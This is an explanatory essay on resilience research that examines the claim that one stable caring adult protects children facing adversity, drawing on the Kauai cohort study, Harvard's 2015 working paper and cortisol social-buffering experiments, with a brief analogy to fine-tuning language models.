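# One stable caring adult as a protective factor in childhood, and what it suggests about AI training data

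## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Resilience researchers in psychology and psychiatry study children who develop well despite serious adversity, which includes abuse, neglect, poverty, a parent's mental illness and other conditions that raise the risk of poor outcomes. They call a child who has faced such adversity resilient if the child does well on the study's chosen measure, which may be school grades, a clean police record or an absence of psychiatric symptoms. Their most frequently repeated finding is that resilient children had a stable relationship with at least one supportive adult, meaning a parent, relative, teacher, mentor or other adult they could rely on.

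Resilience research took shape in the 1970s, when a small group of psychologists and psychiatrists began to study at-risk children who stayed well. Norman Garmezy was known for his work on schizophrenia in adults before he turned to children. Two of his former students, Masten and Cicchetti (2012), in *Risk and resilience in development and psychopathology*, describe his move to the University of Minnesota in 1961 as favorable to the field's later emergence. According to the Star Tribune's obituary, *Norman Garmezy, resilience theory pioneer* (2009), he asked why some children at genetic risk of mental illness languish under stress while others in the same circumstances flourish. Emmy Werner, a professor of human development at the University of California, Davis, followed the children born on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1955 into adulthood. Michael Rutter, a psychiatrist in London, argued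 in *Annual Research Review* that nobody can infer resilience without first measuring the risk and testing whether it acts through the child's environment rather than through inherited genes.

In the 2001 review *Ordinary Magic*, Masten concluded that most resilient children had what other thriving children have, such as competent parents, ties to caring adults and the ability to think clearly and control their own behaviour, rather than extraordinary qualities. Early press coverage had treated these children as marvels, and a 1975 article in the American Psychological Association's newspaper called them "the invulnerables".

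### From a finding to a factor

The best-known version of the claim comes from a 2015 working paper by the National Scientific Council on the Developing Child, a multi-university group of scientists chaired by the Harvard paediatrician Jack Shonkoff. *Supportive Relationships and Active Skill-Building Strengthen the Foundations of Resilience* covers poverty, parental drug abuse and mental illness, war, violence and neglect. It reports that, whatever the hardship, "the single most common finding is that children who end up doing well" had "at least one stable and committed relationship" with a parent, another caregiver or some other supportive adult.

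That sentence summarizes the most common finding in a body of research, and it allows for children who did well without such an adult. The Council also listed three other things that help children facing adversity: a sense of mastery over their lives, skill in planning and self-control, and the support of a faith or cultural tradition. It added that after long periods of severe stress, neither a child's own traits nor the social environment would probably be enough alone.

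Other writers, some of them at Harvard, soon stated the claim more strongly. Walsh (2015) wrote in *The Science of Resilience*, an article about the paper published by the Harvard Graduate School of Education on 23 March, that "every child who winds up doing well has had" such a relationship. A single counter-example would refute that. The Council's web page for the paper, dated 28 May, dropped the word "every", but it also dropped any mention of a most common finding and stated without qualification that science shows resilient children have had such an adult. An undated two-page summary from the Center on the Developing Child at Harvard University, also titled *The Science of Resilience*, changed the "finding" to "the single most common factor" and called relationships "the active ingredient" in resilience. A finding is a research result, whereas a factor is part of a child's life and an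 active ingredient is what produces the effect.

The new wording spread to people who work with children. Fostering Perspectives' *Resilience* uses the phrase "the single most common factor for children who develop resilience". Greenbush's *Responsive Relationships* (2022), a handout for policymakers and programme developers, uses "the most common protective factor". A protective factor, as most researchers use the term, is anything linked to better outcomes under adversity. The working paper also makes a causal claim, since the sentence after the famous one credits these relationships with shielding children from harm, and it gives reasons for that claim. But most of the research it summed up as the "most common finding" could not establish a causal effect.

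### Four claims in one sentence

A reader who meets the slogan can take it in at least four ways:

- Headcount: most resilient children had a supportive adult.
- Forecast: children under adversity who have a supportive adult usually do well.
- Ranking: a supportive adult predicts a good outcome better than other factors do.
- Cause: giving a child a supportive adult makes a good outcome more likely.

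Any one of these can be true while the other three are false, and each calls for different evidence.

The headcount is the easiest to check. Researchers find a group of resilient children and count how many had a supportive adult. Werner (1993), in *Risk, resilience, and recovery*, reported that all the resilient youngsters on Kauai had at least one person who accepted them unconditionally. But a high count means little without the same count among the children who did badly. In a hypothetical group of 300 children under adversity, 100 do well, and 90 of those 100 had a supportive adult. If 180 of the other 200 also had one, then one third of the children with an adult did well (90 of 270), as did one third of those without (10 of 30), so knowing whether a child had a supportive adult is no help in predicting how the child did. If only 120 of the other 200 had one, then 43 per cent of the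 children with an adult did well (90 of 210), against 11 per cent of those without (10 of 90). The headcount is 90 per cent in both cases. A looser definition of a supportive adult also raises the count and makes it less useful for distinguishing one child from another.

Testing the forecast requires a study that starts with all the children under adversity, records which of them have a supportive adult, and then follows how both groups turn out. Ideally, researchers record the adult before they know the outcome, because a grown-up who is doing well may remember a grandmother more warmly than one who is struggling. In the second version of the invented example, children with a supportive adult succeed at four times the rate of those without one, but more than half of them still do badly, so "usually" would be wrong. The forecast's accuracy also depends on how severe the adversity was. The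 Council itself cautioned that children rarely come through extreme adversity such as genocide or famine unharmed, whatever relationships they have.

To test the ranking, researchers must measure several factors in the same children and compare them on a common scale. One such scale is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together, where 0 means they show no such tendency. Researchers usually express a gap between two groups in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread of scores in a group. IQ tests have an SD of 15 points, so half an SD is 7.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of half an SD moves a child from the middle of the group to above about 69 per cent of it, and a gain of 0.2 SD moves the child above about 58 per cent.

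"Most common finding" is a count of studies, so it provides no such comparison. A factor that researchers look for often will turn up often, even if its effect is small. It is also not clear that the supportive adult is the most common finding. In a review of the field, Masten and Coatsworth (1998) named relationships with caring adults and good intellectual functioning as the two most widely reported predictors of resilience, and did not put either ahead of the other. The ranking has spread anyway. Practice Notes, a newsletter for practitioners, attributed to Werner the view that one accepting person was "the single most important factor". *How Children Beat the Odds*, an account of her 1992 book from her own university, UC Davis, has the more careful "one of the most important factors". In her 1993 article, Werner put supportive relationships first only among the sources of self-esteem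 and of children's confidence in their own abilities.

The causal claim matters most to anyone who wants to help a child, and popular accounts tend to assume it. Walsh (2015), in *The Path to Resilience*, introduced a series of videos on how resilience is "built, one positive adult relationship at a time". Counts and correlations can't show whether this is true, because children who have such adults may differ from other children in ways that would have helped them anyway.

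### Help for everyone, or help for children in trouble

Even if the adult does cause better outcomes, the size of the benefit may depend on whether the child faces adversity. A promotive effect is about the same size for children with and without adversity, while a buffering effect is larger for children under adversity. The invented averages below, from a wellbeing scale with an SD of 10, show the same four groups of children under each pattern.

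| Group | Average if the effect is promotive | Average if the effect is buffering |
|---|---|---|
| Low adversity, no supportive adult | 50 | 50 |
| Low adversity, supportive adult | 55 | 51 |
| High adversity, no supportive adult | 40 | 40 |
| High adversity, supportive adult | 45 | 46 |

In the promotive column, children with a caring adult score 5 points (half an SD) higher than children without one, at either level of adversity. Children under high adversity score 10 points lower than those under low adversity, whether or not they have an adult. In the buffering column, children with an adult score 1 point higher under low adversity and 6 points higher under high adversity. The gap between low and high adversity is therefore 10 points for children without an adult and 5 points for children with one.

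Statisticians look for buffering with an equation of the form

score = a + b × adversity + c × adult + d × (adversity × adult)

in which adversity and adult each equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. The last term is the interaction. Its coefficient, d, is the benefit of the adult under high adversity minus the benefit under low adversity: 5 − 5 = 0 in the promotive column and 6 − 1 = 5 in the buffering one.

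Popular literature often uses the word "buffer", but the evidence Masten reviewed in 2001 mostly pointed to promotive effects. Studies had not often found significant interactions, and their results were inconsistent. This may be partly because interactions are harder to detect than overall differences and the studies used different methods. The best evidence of buffering was for intelligence, which seemed to protect children in very hard circumstances, particularly against antisocial behaviour. There was some evidence that good parenting did the same. For outcomes in general, Masten and Coatsworth noted that a close bond with an effective parent is associated with better results among children with ordinary lives as well as those who face abuse, homelessness or conflict between their parents.

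Many of the classic studies could not have distinguished the two patterns because they compared only high-risk children who did well with high-risk children who did badly (the bottom half of the table). Masten described a study in which she and her colleagues also included young people who had faced little adversity. Those who were doing well had much the same parenting and intellectual ability whether their lives had been hard or easy, and both groups differed sharply from the young people who had faced hardship and were struggling. The fourth group, children who did badly despite an easy start, was too small to analyse. If that picture is right, a supportive adult is something that all children need and that children in hardship more often lack, more than a special remedy for hardship.

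### Why random assignment matters

The main obstacle to the causal claim is that children influence how much support they get from adults. Werner reported that on Kauai, active and sociable babies who slept and ate well drew warmer responses from their mothers and other caregivers, and in middle childhood they relied on a wider circle of caring adults. Ten-year-olds who did well at school attracted more help as teenagers. Masten made the same point about parents. In one study, parenting quality and children's competence each predicted changes in the other. A calm and capable mother may also pass on part of her temperament genetically, which makes the effect of her care harder to isolate.

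A second invented example shows how far this can mislead. In it, 100 easygoing children and 100 difficult ones all face adversity. Seventy per cent of the easygoing children will do well and 30 per cent of the difficult ones, and a supportive adult makes no difference to either group. But adults take to the easygoing children more readily, so 80 of them have a supportive adult and only 20 of the difficult ones do. Among the 100 children with an adult, 56 easygoing and 6 difficult ones do well, 62 in all. Among the 100 without, 14 easygoing and 24 difficult ones do well, 38 in all. A researcher would see 62 per cent against 38 and might well conclude that the adults had helped a great deal.

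Researchers can try to correct for this by measuring temperament and comparing children with similar temperaments, but they can correct only for the traits they measure, and only as well as they measure them. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides which children get an adult, the two groups will have about the same number of easygoing children, and of clever, pretty or lucky ones. In the invented example, both groups would then come out at 50 per cent, showing that the adult had no effect. Masten called such trials a powerful test of ideas from resilience research and gave an early example, a 1999 experiment by Marion Forgatch and David DeGarmo with families going through divorce. Their programme improved the parenting, and the children appeared to do better as a result.

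Trials are limited too, because researchers cannot randomly assign a child a devoted grandmother. They can assign a foster family, a course for parents or a mentor, meaning an adult whom a programme matches to a child. A mentor who visits for an hour a week may achieve little even if a grandmother who has been there since birth achieves a great deal. A disappointing trial is therefore stronger evidence against the programme than against the claim that a stable, caring adult protects children. A successful trial shows that an adult can help, but not that such help is why most resilient children did well.

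People have asked the same question about artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn from a very mixed set of examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes fraud, cruelty and bad advice. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples they have chosen. Some optimists hope that a little good guidance can outweigh mostly poor examples, as one steady adult seems to do in a hard childhood, and so improve a model's alignment, the degree to which its aims and behaviour are those its developers and users intend. That hope depends on the causal claim, which is the hardest of the four to establish in children. It is easier to test with models because researchers can train two copies that differ only in the guidance they receive, and a model's traits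 do not affect which guidance it gets, as a child's charm might.

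## The Kauai study of children born in 1955

In 1955 a team of paediatricians, psychologists, psychiatrists, public health workers and social workers began to follow all 698 babies born that year on Kauai. They wanted to record how every pregnancy on the island turned out, and how complications at birth and a hard upbringing affected children in the long run. Most of the families were of Japanese, Filipino or Hawaiian descent. Fifty-four per cent of the children grew up in poverty, with fathers who did unskilled or semi-skilled work on the sugar and pineapple plantations. The team gathered information at birth and at ages 1, 2, 10, 18, 32 and 40.

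The researchers first asked what made children vulnerable, and according to Werner they took up resilience only as the study went on. The design's main strength for the claim about caring adults is that the team observed the children's early care and temperament long before anyone knew how the children would turn out.

### Who counted as resilient

The researchers classed 201 children, about a third of the survivors, as high-risk (Werner's 2005 summary, *Resilience and Recovery*, gives 210). These children were born poor, had moderate to severe complications around birth, and lived with constant family conflict or with a parent's alcoholism or mental illness. About two in three developed serious learning or behaviour problems by age 10, or had mental health problems, a delinquency record or a teenage pregnancy by 18.

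The other 72 counted as resilient because they got through both childhood and adolescence without a serious learning or behaviour problem. As far as the researchers could tell from interviews in the last year of high school and from community records, these 72 had succeeded at school, managed their home and social lives well, and wanted to use whatever opportunities came their way. The standard was demanding, since a boy who was in serious trouble at 10 and had recovered by 18 would not have met it.

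When the resilient group were 32, the team reached 88 per cent of them, about 63 people. It rated each person's adult life using an interview and records from the courts, the state mental health department and the Veterans Administration. A good rating required reasonable success and satisfaction in work, family and social life. Crime, abuse of a partner or child, unpaid child support, addiction and psychiatric disorder counted against a person. With two exceptions, both children of depressed mothers, the resilient group had done better than their high-risk peers in education and work, and as well as people from secure, better-off homes.

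The adult rating also included how well people got on with their partners, children, parents and friends. So when Werner lists support from a spouse among the qualities that resilient people shared in their thirties, she is partly describing the outcome. Support in childhood makes a better test because it came before the adult rating.

### Who the adults were

Popular accounts of the study repeat Werner's statement that all the resilient youngsters had someone who accepted them unconditionally. She meant acceptance whatever the child's temperament, looks or intelligence, and she thought it essential that the child feel special to the other person. Most of these children formed this bond early, with a parent or, failing that, a grandparent or a favourite aunt or uncle. All of them had the chance in infancy to become close to at least one caregiver who gave them plenty of attention, and few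 were separated from their main caregiver for long in the first year.

Some of the people on Werner's list were not yet adults for at least part of the child's early life. Older brothers and sisters often stood in for parents, especially when a mother or father was in hospital or had left after a divorce. Regular babysitters did too. Outside the family, many of the children had a favourite teacher who became a friend and confidant, and others turned to neighbours, a youth leader or a minister. *Some at-risk kids do OK .... Why?* (Creamer, 2006), an article based on an interview with Werner, gives an equally broad list, on which a mentor can be any caring adult, from a school counsellor to an "auntie".

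The slogan's "at least one" is a minimum. The typical resilient child on Kauai had a network of relatives, neighbours, friends and elders to turn to in a crisis. In a UC Davis summary of her 2001 book, Werner described a chain of protective factors that "had many links", and she did not single out any one person or factor as the explanation.

### What the other 129 children had

Werner's 1993 article does not report how many of the 129 other high-risk children also had someone who accepted them unconditionally. The table shows how much the other figures change with that number. The figures in the first column are invented, and the rest are calculated from them and the real totals of 72 and 129.

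| Other high-risk children with such an adult (invented) | All high-risk children with such an adult | Share of these who were resilient |
|---|---|---|
| 129 of 129 | 201 | 36% |
| 100 of 129 | 172 | 42% |
| 20 of 129 | 92 | 78% |

In the first row, every high-risk child had someone, so having an adult doesn't help predict who will do well. In the second row, a child with an adult has a 42 per cent chance of doing well, hardly better than the 36 per cent for high-risk children in general. In the last row, having an adult is a good sign. A child with such an adult is more likely than not to do well only if fewer than 72 of the other 129 had one. Werner included so many kinds of people that 72 or more of those children could easily have had one.

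If all the resilient children had such a person, then no child without one was resilient, whichever row is true. In the second row, 29 children had no such person. If having one made no difference, about 10 of them should have done well anyway, and it is unlikely that none would have done so by chance. Unconditional acceptance may therefore have been close to a requirement for doing well on Kauai but still a poor predictor of which children would do well, because so many who had it did badly.

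That reading depends on how the researchers decided who had been accepted unconditionally. Werner names no scale or rating for it, and the sentence appears in her discussion of lessons for social programmes rather than in her account of the statistical analysis. A researcher who looks for a devoted aunt in the life story of a person who turned out well will probably find one, but might pay less attention to the same aunt in the story of a man with a prison record. Werner and her co-author Ruth Smith, a clinical psychologist on Kauai, compared the resilient children with high-risk peers of the same age and sex who had serious problems. The 1993 article reports many differences between the two groups, but a difference in unconditional acceptance is not among them.

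*Role of Caring Adults in the Lives of Children of Alcoholics* (Werner and Johnson, 2004) comes closest to the missing comparison. It looked at 65 people from the Kauai study who had an alcoholic parent. Those who had become competent adults by their early thirties had relied on significantly more sources of support in childhood and youth than those who had serious problems. The two groups did not differ significantly in social class, so class is unlikely to explain the gap. Because the study includes people who did badly as well as people who did well, it is evidence for a link between support and outcome. But the finding concerns the number of sources of support, and does not show that having one supporter rather than none makes the difference.

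Werner also reports on the 103 members of the cohort with a juvenile record. Of those who committed no crimes as adults, one in four had grown up with a parent absent for long periods, compared with five in six of those who did commit crimes as adults. Three quarters of the males and 90 per cent of the females avoided arrest as adults. If the overall figure was about 80 per cent, then roughly 5 per cent of the delinquents whose parents had both stayed went on to adult crime, against almost half of those with an absent parent. That large gap is the kind of result that is useful for forecasting. However, the figures concern whether parents lived at home, and a home that a parent has left is likely to differ from others in money and conflict as well as in affection.

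The age at which researchers assess people also affects who counts as a success. Werner reported in 2005 that most of the high-risk teenagers with serious problems had recovered by 40. They had stable marriages and jobs and were on good terms with their children. Many of the 129 "failures" at 18 would therefore have been successes at 40, and any link between a childhood supporter and a good outcome would have to be recalculated. The people whose lives improved had received warmer care as infants than those whose lives did not. They were also more sociable and better at reading and solving problems, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the care.

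### How much support at home predicted

Werner and Smith tried to separate these influences with a path analysis. In this method, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from earlier conditions to the later ones they might affect. They then estimate the strength of each arrow while holding constant the other conditions that point to the same outcome. In Werner and Smith's version, each condition, such as school competence, is a "latent variable", a composite of several measurements.

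The study gives less support to the importance of a caring adult than popular accounts suggest, and it does not show that a supportive adult matters more than every other factor. The parents' competence and the support available in the childhood home were modestly linked to how well people were doing at 32, but had less direct influence than people's own abilities, self-esteem, temperament, and confidence that they could shape events. Werner also named reading skill in fourth grade, at about age 10, as one of the strongest predictors of a successful adult life among the high-risk children.

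The direct effect of support can be much smaller than its total effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rise of one SD in childhood support raises a child's competence by 0.4 SD, that a rise of one SD in competence raises the adult outcome by 0.5 SD, and that support also raises the adult outcome directly by 0.1 SD. The direct effect of support is then a fifth of that of competence. But support also adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 SD through competence, so its total effect is 0.3 SD. A grandmother who teaches a child to read and to expect success may have helped that child a great deal even if her direct effect on the adult outcome is small.

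Some of the links on Kauai fit this pattern. Children whose parents responded warmly to them as babies and toddlers tended to be more independent at 2 and to do better at school at 10. Children who did better at school at 10 were more self-confident at 18. Among the more confident 18-year-olds, the men were less distressed at 32 and the women had more people to support them. Werner thought that a feeling that the odds could be overcome was central to the lives of resilient people, and that the luckier ones had acquired it early from caring adults.

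But a path analysis can't confirm that story. The researchers choose the direction of the arrows, and they can allow only for conditions they have measured and put in the diagram. On Kauai, support at home went together with other advantages. Better-educated parents gave their children more emotional support, even when the family was poor. Their children were also healthier, missed less school through illness, and read better. Werner and Smith measured education and could allow for it, but they didn't measure the genes that parents and children share.

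### Men and women

Support from other people tended to matter more for high-risk men than for high-risk women. For women, their own qualities were consistently better predictors than support from others. These predictors from Werner's article show the difference at each stage of childhood.

| Stage | Predicted adult success better for men | Predicted adult success better for women |
|---|---|---|
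| Infancy | Mother's education, her warmth towards the child at 2, a stable family | An engaging, sociable temperament |
| Middle childhood | Emotional support from the family, fewer children in the family, more adults outside the home whose company the child liked | Problem-solving skill at 10, a mother with a high school diploma and a steady job |
| Late adolescence | A teacher as mentor or role model, regular household chores | Self-esteem, a sense of control over events, realistic plans for education and work |

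If this pattern holds generally, a single figure for "the effect of a supportive adult" would combine two different effects, one for boys and one for girls. A supportive adult would also be more likely to help boys, who on Kauai were more likely than girls to be in difficulty. But a mother with a diploma and a job, whom Werner described as a role model, was one of the best predictors of a girl's success, so the table does not show that adults were unimportant to girls. Dividing 201 people by sex also makes every estimate less certain, and the article reports which predictors were stronger without saying by how much. The result is more a reason to look for the same difference in other studies than a basis for designing a programme.

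### Children who recruit their supporters

Easy, sociable babies tended to draw more support, which complicates the causal claim more than any other result. Caregivers tended to call the resilient girls "affectionate" and "cuddly" at age 1, and the boys "good natured". The paediatricians and psychologists who examined the children at 20 months also judged the future resilient children more alert, more independent and more sociable than the high-risk children who later had problems. Their judgements make it less likely that the earlier descriptions only reflected how loving the mothers were.

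Difficult babies, by contrast, were somewhat more likely to have behaviour problems at home and in class at age 10, and children with such problems had fewer people to turn to as teenagers. A child's early temperament could thus affect how much support they had ten or fifteen years later. Werner's earlier work on 49 children of alcoholics, all raised in chronic poverty, is consistent with this. According to the medical news site MDedge, 59 per cent of them seemed to be coping well at 18, and one trait those young people shared was a knack for getting positive attention.

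Werner wrote in 2005 that resilient children seemed "especially adept at 'recruiting'" substitute parents. Her explanation drew on a 1983 theory by the psychologists Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney, which describes three ways a person's genes can become tied to their surroundings. Parents provide both a child's genes and the child's home. People also respond to a child's looks, temperament and intelligence, as they did to the cheerful babies on Kauai. As children grow up, they also choose surroundings that suit them.

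Werner found signs of all three. As the young people grew up, their own choices gradually replaced the parental home as an influence, and many of the resilient ones left home after high school, and often the island, for places they felt suited them better. The surroundings they chose rewarded their abilities and kept them active and outgoing. Other people's reactions to them mattered at every age.

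On this account, children gain a supportive adult partly because of the same qualities that help them do well, as in the earlier example of easygoing and difficult children. This could inflate the adult's apparent effect slightly or explain nearly all of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the Kauai data. Werner called for more studies of twins and adopted children to measure how much is genetic, and researchers have since studied a similar question in British twins followed from age 5 to 18.

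The adult can still matter, because a cheerful child may attract a good teacher who then makes the child more competent. In that case both have contributed, and taking the teacher away would do harm. Werner believed that the adults helped. She pointed out that children with a mentally ill parent could get away from the trouble at home by spending time with adults outside the family. She concluded that communities should strengthen such ties, and that help should go first to children who lacked them.

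The study is least informative about shy or irritable children whom no adult has taken to. Werner stressed that the resilient group had managed with informal help from family and neighbours, without any special programme. An assigned mentor might do more for one of these shy or irritable children than for a popular child, who has other people to turn to, or might do less because the mentor and child never become close. In 2005 Werner expected the benefits of programmes to vary with children's dispositions and abilities, and she advised against promoting any particular treatment before an independent evaluation.

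Among the young offenders on Kauai, those who later stayed out of trouble had parents, grandparents or aunts who took a more active part in putting them back on course. Werner judged that neither foster homes nor the state youth correctional facility adequately replaced parents for the persistent offenders. This is a discouraging hint about adults provided by the authorities, but courts and welfare agencies tend to remove the children who are already in the most trouble, so these children's poor results may be weak evidence of what a foster parent can do.

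## Harvard's 2015 working paper and the effect of an adult on stress

Werner found that the resilient children on Kauai had someone devoted to them, but she could not tell from her records what that devotion did inside the child. In its 2015 working paper, the National Scientific Council on the Developing Child proposes that a dependable adult keeps the child's stress response from running so long that it damages developing organs, and also helps the child learn self-control. Researchers can test the first half of that account in short experiments, where they mildly frighten or embarrass children, with and without an adult's help, and measure a stress hormone in their saliva.

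### The Council's explanation

The Council uses the term "serve and return" for everyday exchanges between small children and the people who look after them. A baby babbles or cries, an adult responds, and the baby responds in turn. The Council holds that healthy brain development depends on steady exchanges of this kind. When a child goes without them, or keeps losing them, the child's body activates its stress response, as it would under a serious threat.

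At first the stress response protects the child. But a response that is too strong or lasts too long wears down the brain, the heart and blood vessels, the immune system and the metabolism, which the Council calls "toxic stress". If a caring adult provides or restores the missing exchanges, the stress response returns to its normal level, which prevents the damage. The hardship may continue, but it now counts as "tolerable stress". A milder category, "positive stress", covers passing troubles such as a minor infection, a failed test or flubbed lines in a play, which can help children grow if adults support them.

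These definitions make the central claim hard to test. The paper gives no hormone level or length of time at which tolerable stress becomes toxic. Stress counts as tolerable when an adult helped and the child escaped lasting harm, so the claim that supportive adults turn toxic stress into tolerable stress is close to true by definition. To test it, researchers need a measure of stress that doesn't depend on knowing who helped the child or how the child turned out.

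The second part of the explanation is that responsive adults help children learn to plan, control impulses and adjust to change. These skills begin to develop in infancy and do not fully mature until the age of 25 to 30, so adults have many years in which to help. This help does not depend on the stress system, so a teacher who shows a disorganised 12-year-old how to plan a week's homework may do lasting good without lowering the child's stress hormones.

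The Council uses a balance scale to sum up its account. Violence, poverty and maltreatment weigh down one side, while supportive relationships, chances to build skills and practice with manageable challenges weigh down the other. The position of the fulcrum represents the temperament and abilities a child is born with, and it makes the scale easier to tip one way than the other. Experience can gradually move the fulcrum, though this becomes harder with age.

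On a seesaw, the pull of each side is its weight multiplied by its distance from the fulcrum, so 20 kilos of good experience can balance 60 kilos of bad if the good side is three times as long. By this analogy, one relationship could outweigh a great deal of hardship for one child but not for another who has the same experiences and a different fulcrum. But nobody has measured the experiences or located the fulcrum, so the analogy can fit any outcome after the event. It can also include the other three factors on the Council's list, such as a sense of mastery, so an adult is only one weight among several.

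### Measuring stress in saliva

Most of these experiments measure the hormone cortisol. When the brain registers a threat, the hypothalamus, a small region at its base, sends a chemical signal to the pituitary gland just below. The pituitary releases a second hormone into the blood, which prompts the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, to make cortisol. Cortisol shifts the body's resources from growth and repair to immediate action, and it also acts on the brain to help end the response. It peaks in the blood after about half an hour. Some of it passes into saliva, so researchers can track the whole rise and fall by collecting a child's saliva every 10 or 20 minutes.

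According to the Council, cortisol in a healthy response rises sharply, falls quickly, and rises less when the same kind of stress recurs. The system can go wrong by failing to switch off, failing to adapt, or failing to respond in the first place, so a low cortisol reading does not always indicate a healthy response.

Researchers use "social buffering" to mean that a companion's presence reduces this response, or speeds recovery from it, without changing the threat itself. This is narrower than the buffering effect defined earlier, and it leaves out much of what a good adult does. For example, an aunt who takes a child away from a violent father ends the threat, but experiments on social buffering don't measure the value of doing so.

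### Mothers, aunts and babysitters

Some of the first evidence came from studies of monkeys in the 1970s. Seymour Levine's laboratory took infants from their mothers, who fought back hard. The infants' cortisol rose sharply if they stayed apart for half an hour. When the researchers reunited mother and infant immediately, cortisol half an hour later was normal or only slightly raised, although the capture had plainly upset both animals.

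In 1978 Christopher Coe and others in the same laboratory tested whether another adult could calm an infant in its mother's place. They removed the mothers of infant squirrel monkeys and left the infants in a group with a familiar pregnant female, who tried to comfort them. Infants that she carried stopped showing distress, but their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, were as high as if they had been alone.

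Experiments on rats reveal more about the mechanism. *The Neurobiology of Infant Attachment-Trauma and Disruption of Parent–Infant Interactions*, a 2022 review, reports that a mother's presence blocks the response of her pups' amygdala, a brain region central to fear. In pups 10 to 15 days old, researchers could restore the response by infusing rats' natural stress hormone into the amygdala while the mother was there. This is strong evidence that the mother's presence works by keeping the hormone low. But the effect varies even in rats. *Social Behavior and Neurogenesis*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which the effect's size and even its direction could depend on the kind of stress, the timing and the company the animal had.

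Human babies may be less particular than squirrel monkeys about who comforts them. In 1992, Megan Gunnar, a psychologist who had worked with Levine, and several colleagues published an experiment in which nine-month-olds spent half an hour with a sitter instead of their mothers. Cortisol rose less in babies whose sitter was warm and playful than in those whose sitter was busy and distant. This experiment tests the claim about supportive adults more directly than most of the later work, because the researchers varied how the adult behaved, and the adult was not a parent.

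Gunnar's group then studied toddlers with their parents. In one study, 15-month-olds received routine injections, and in another, 18-month-olds met a live clown, two loud puppets and a robot that tooted a horn. In both studies, fearful children's cortisol rose only if they were insecurely attached to the parent who was with them, meaning that they did not readily use that parent as a source of comfort. Researchers can't assign secure attachment at random, so something else about these families may explain part of the difference.

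In Berlin, Lilo Ahnert and her colleagues tested whether securely attached toddlers stay calmer than others when their mothers leave. They measured cortisol in the saliva of children between one and two years old who were starting at a childcare centre. While the mothers were still coming along to help them settle in, the securely attached children had lower cortisol than the insecurely attached ones. Once the mothers stopped coming, the secure children's cortisol rose to the same high level as the others', so the mothers' effect depended on their being there. If years of good care mainly protected children by making their stress systems calmer, the secure children should have kept some of their advantage after their mothers left, although toddlers may be too young to show this.

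### A speech in front of judges

For older children, most researchers use a version of the Trier Social Stress Test. The child has a few minutes to prepare a speech, delivers it to unsmiling judges, and then does mental arithmetic aloud. The test reliably raises cortisol in people of many ages.

Hostinar (2013), in *The impacts of social support and early life stress on stress reactivity*, gave a stress test to 162 young people, some aged 9 or 10 and the others 15 or 16. About half had grown up in their birth families and half had been adopted from orphanages. Each was randomly assigned to prepare a speech with either a parent or a supportive stranger, who then left the room. A 2015 paper by Hostinar, Johnson and Gunnar reported the results for those raised in their birth families. The younger children showed no cortisol response to the test if they had prepared with a parent, but did if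 they had prepared with the stranger. The teenagers' cortisol rose steeply whoever had helped them, although they reported feeling as close to their parents as the younger children did.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that five minutes with a parent can prevent a cortisol response, but dividing 162 people by age, adoption and type of helper leaves only about 20 in each group. The adopted children, who had lived through the most serious adversity of anyone in the experiment, did not show the usual benefit. *Parental emotional support and social buffering*, a study of 159 young people, 78 of whom had once lived in institutions, reports that parents reduced the response in those 78 only if they were high in emotional support.

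In *The roles of puberty and age*, Doom, Hostinar and colleagues (2015) investigated why parents lose this effect on teenagers' cortisol. They tested 75 young people, chosen so that some of the same age were at different stages of puberty, and found that the effect weakened with puberty rather than with age. Best friends did not take over the parents' role. In a later experiment, teenagers who prepared with a best friend had a larger cortisol response than those who prepared with a parent. According to a 2023 review, *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents*, nobody knows whether parents still help when a teenager faces pain or surgery instead of judges.

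Many of the adults in resilience research enter a child's life late, like the teachers who mentored teenage boys on Kauai. If it is mainly parents who lower a child's cortisol, and mainly before puberty, those teachers probably helped in some other way, if they helped at all.

A larger experiment did not replicate the 2015 result. Parenteau, Alen and colleagues (2020), in *Parenting matters*, randomly assigned 180 children aged 9 to 11 to prepare for a speech with a parent, to prepare alone, or to skip the speech and talk about a favourite book or film. Parents could help however felt natural, with ideas or hugs. The table shows the average change in cortisol from just before the speech to 20 minutes after the test, on a logarithmic scale where higher numbers mean a larger rise.

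| Condition | All children | No parent with a four-year degree | A parent with a four-year degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, prepared with a parent | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Speech, prepared alone | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| No speech | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.08 |

On average, a parent's help made no significant difference to children's stress response. The response was smaller with a parent's help among children of less educated parents, and larger among children of graduates. Parenteau and colleagues suggest that highly educated parents may have coached their children to perform well instead of comforting them. Their videos do not confirm this, since how warm, involved or controlling the parents appeared was not related to their education or to the child's cortisol. The encouraging result for less educated families also comes from a small group, as only about 35 of the children had no parent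 with a four-year degree, or roughly a dozen in each condition.

Two differences from Hostinar's experiment might explain the different average. The judges were in the room, whereas the children in Hostinar's experiment heard recordings and believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror. This experiment also compared a parent's help with preparing alone, whereas Hostinar's compared it with a stranger's help. Even so, a parent who means to help can make a child more tense.

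Older brothers and sisters often stood in for parents on Kauai, but siblings have done no better at reducing stress in this kind of test. Han, Thwaites and colleagues (2025), in *Social buffering by siblings in childhood and adolescence*, ran the speech test over video calls with 72 children and 65 adolescents, each of whom prepared with a twin or older sibling or with a stranger. Siblings made no significant difference to the children, or to adolescents with few symptoms of depression. Adolescents with many such symptoms did have a smaller cortisol response when a sibling helped. But there were only 29 of them, and the researchers had expected siblings to help children more than adolescents and to help depressed participants least, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

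### The mother's picture and the amygdala

The amygdala acts earlier in the stress response than cortisol does. In *Maternal Buffering of Human Amygdala-Prefrontal Circuitry During Childhood but Not During Adolescence* (2014), Gee and colleagues scanned young people's brains while they looked at pictures of their mothers and of strangers. Pictures of the mother suppressed activity in children's amygdalas but not in adolescents'. They also made the children's connections between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, which helps regulate emotion, look more like an adult's.

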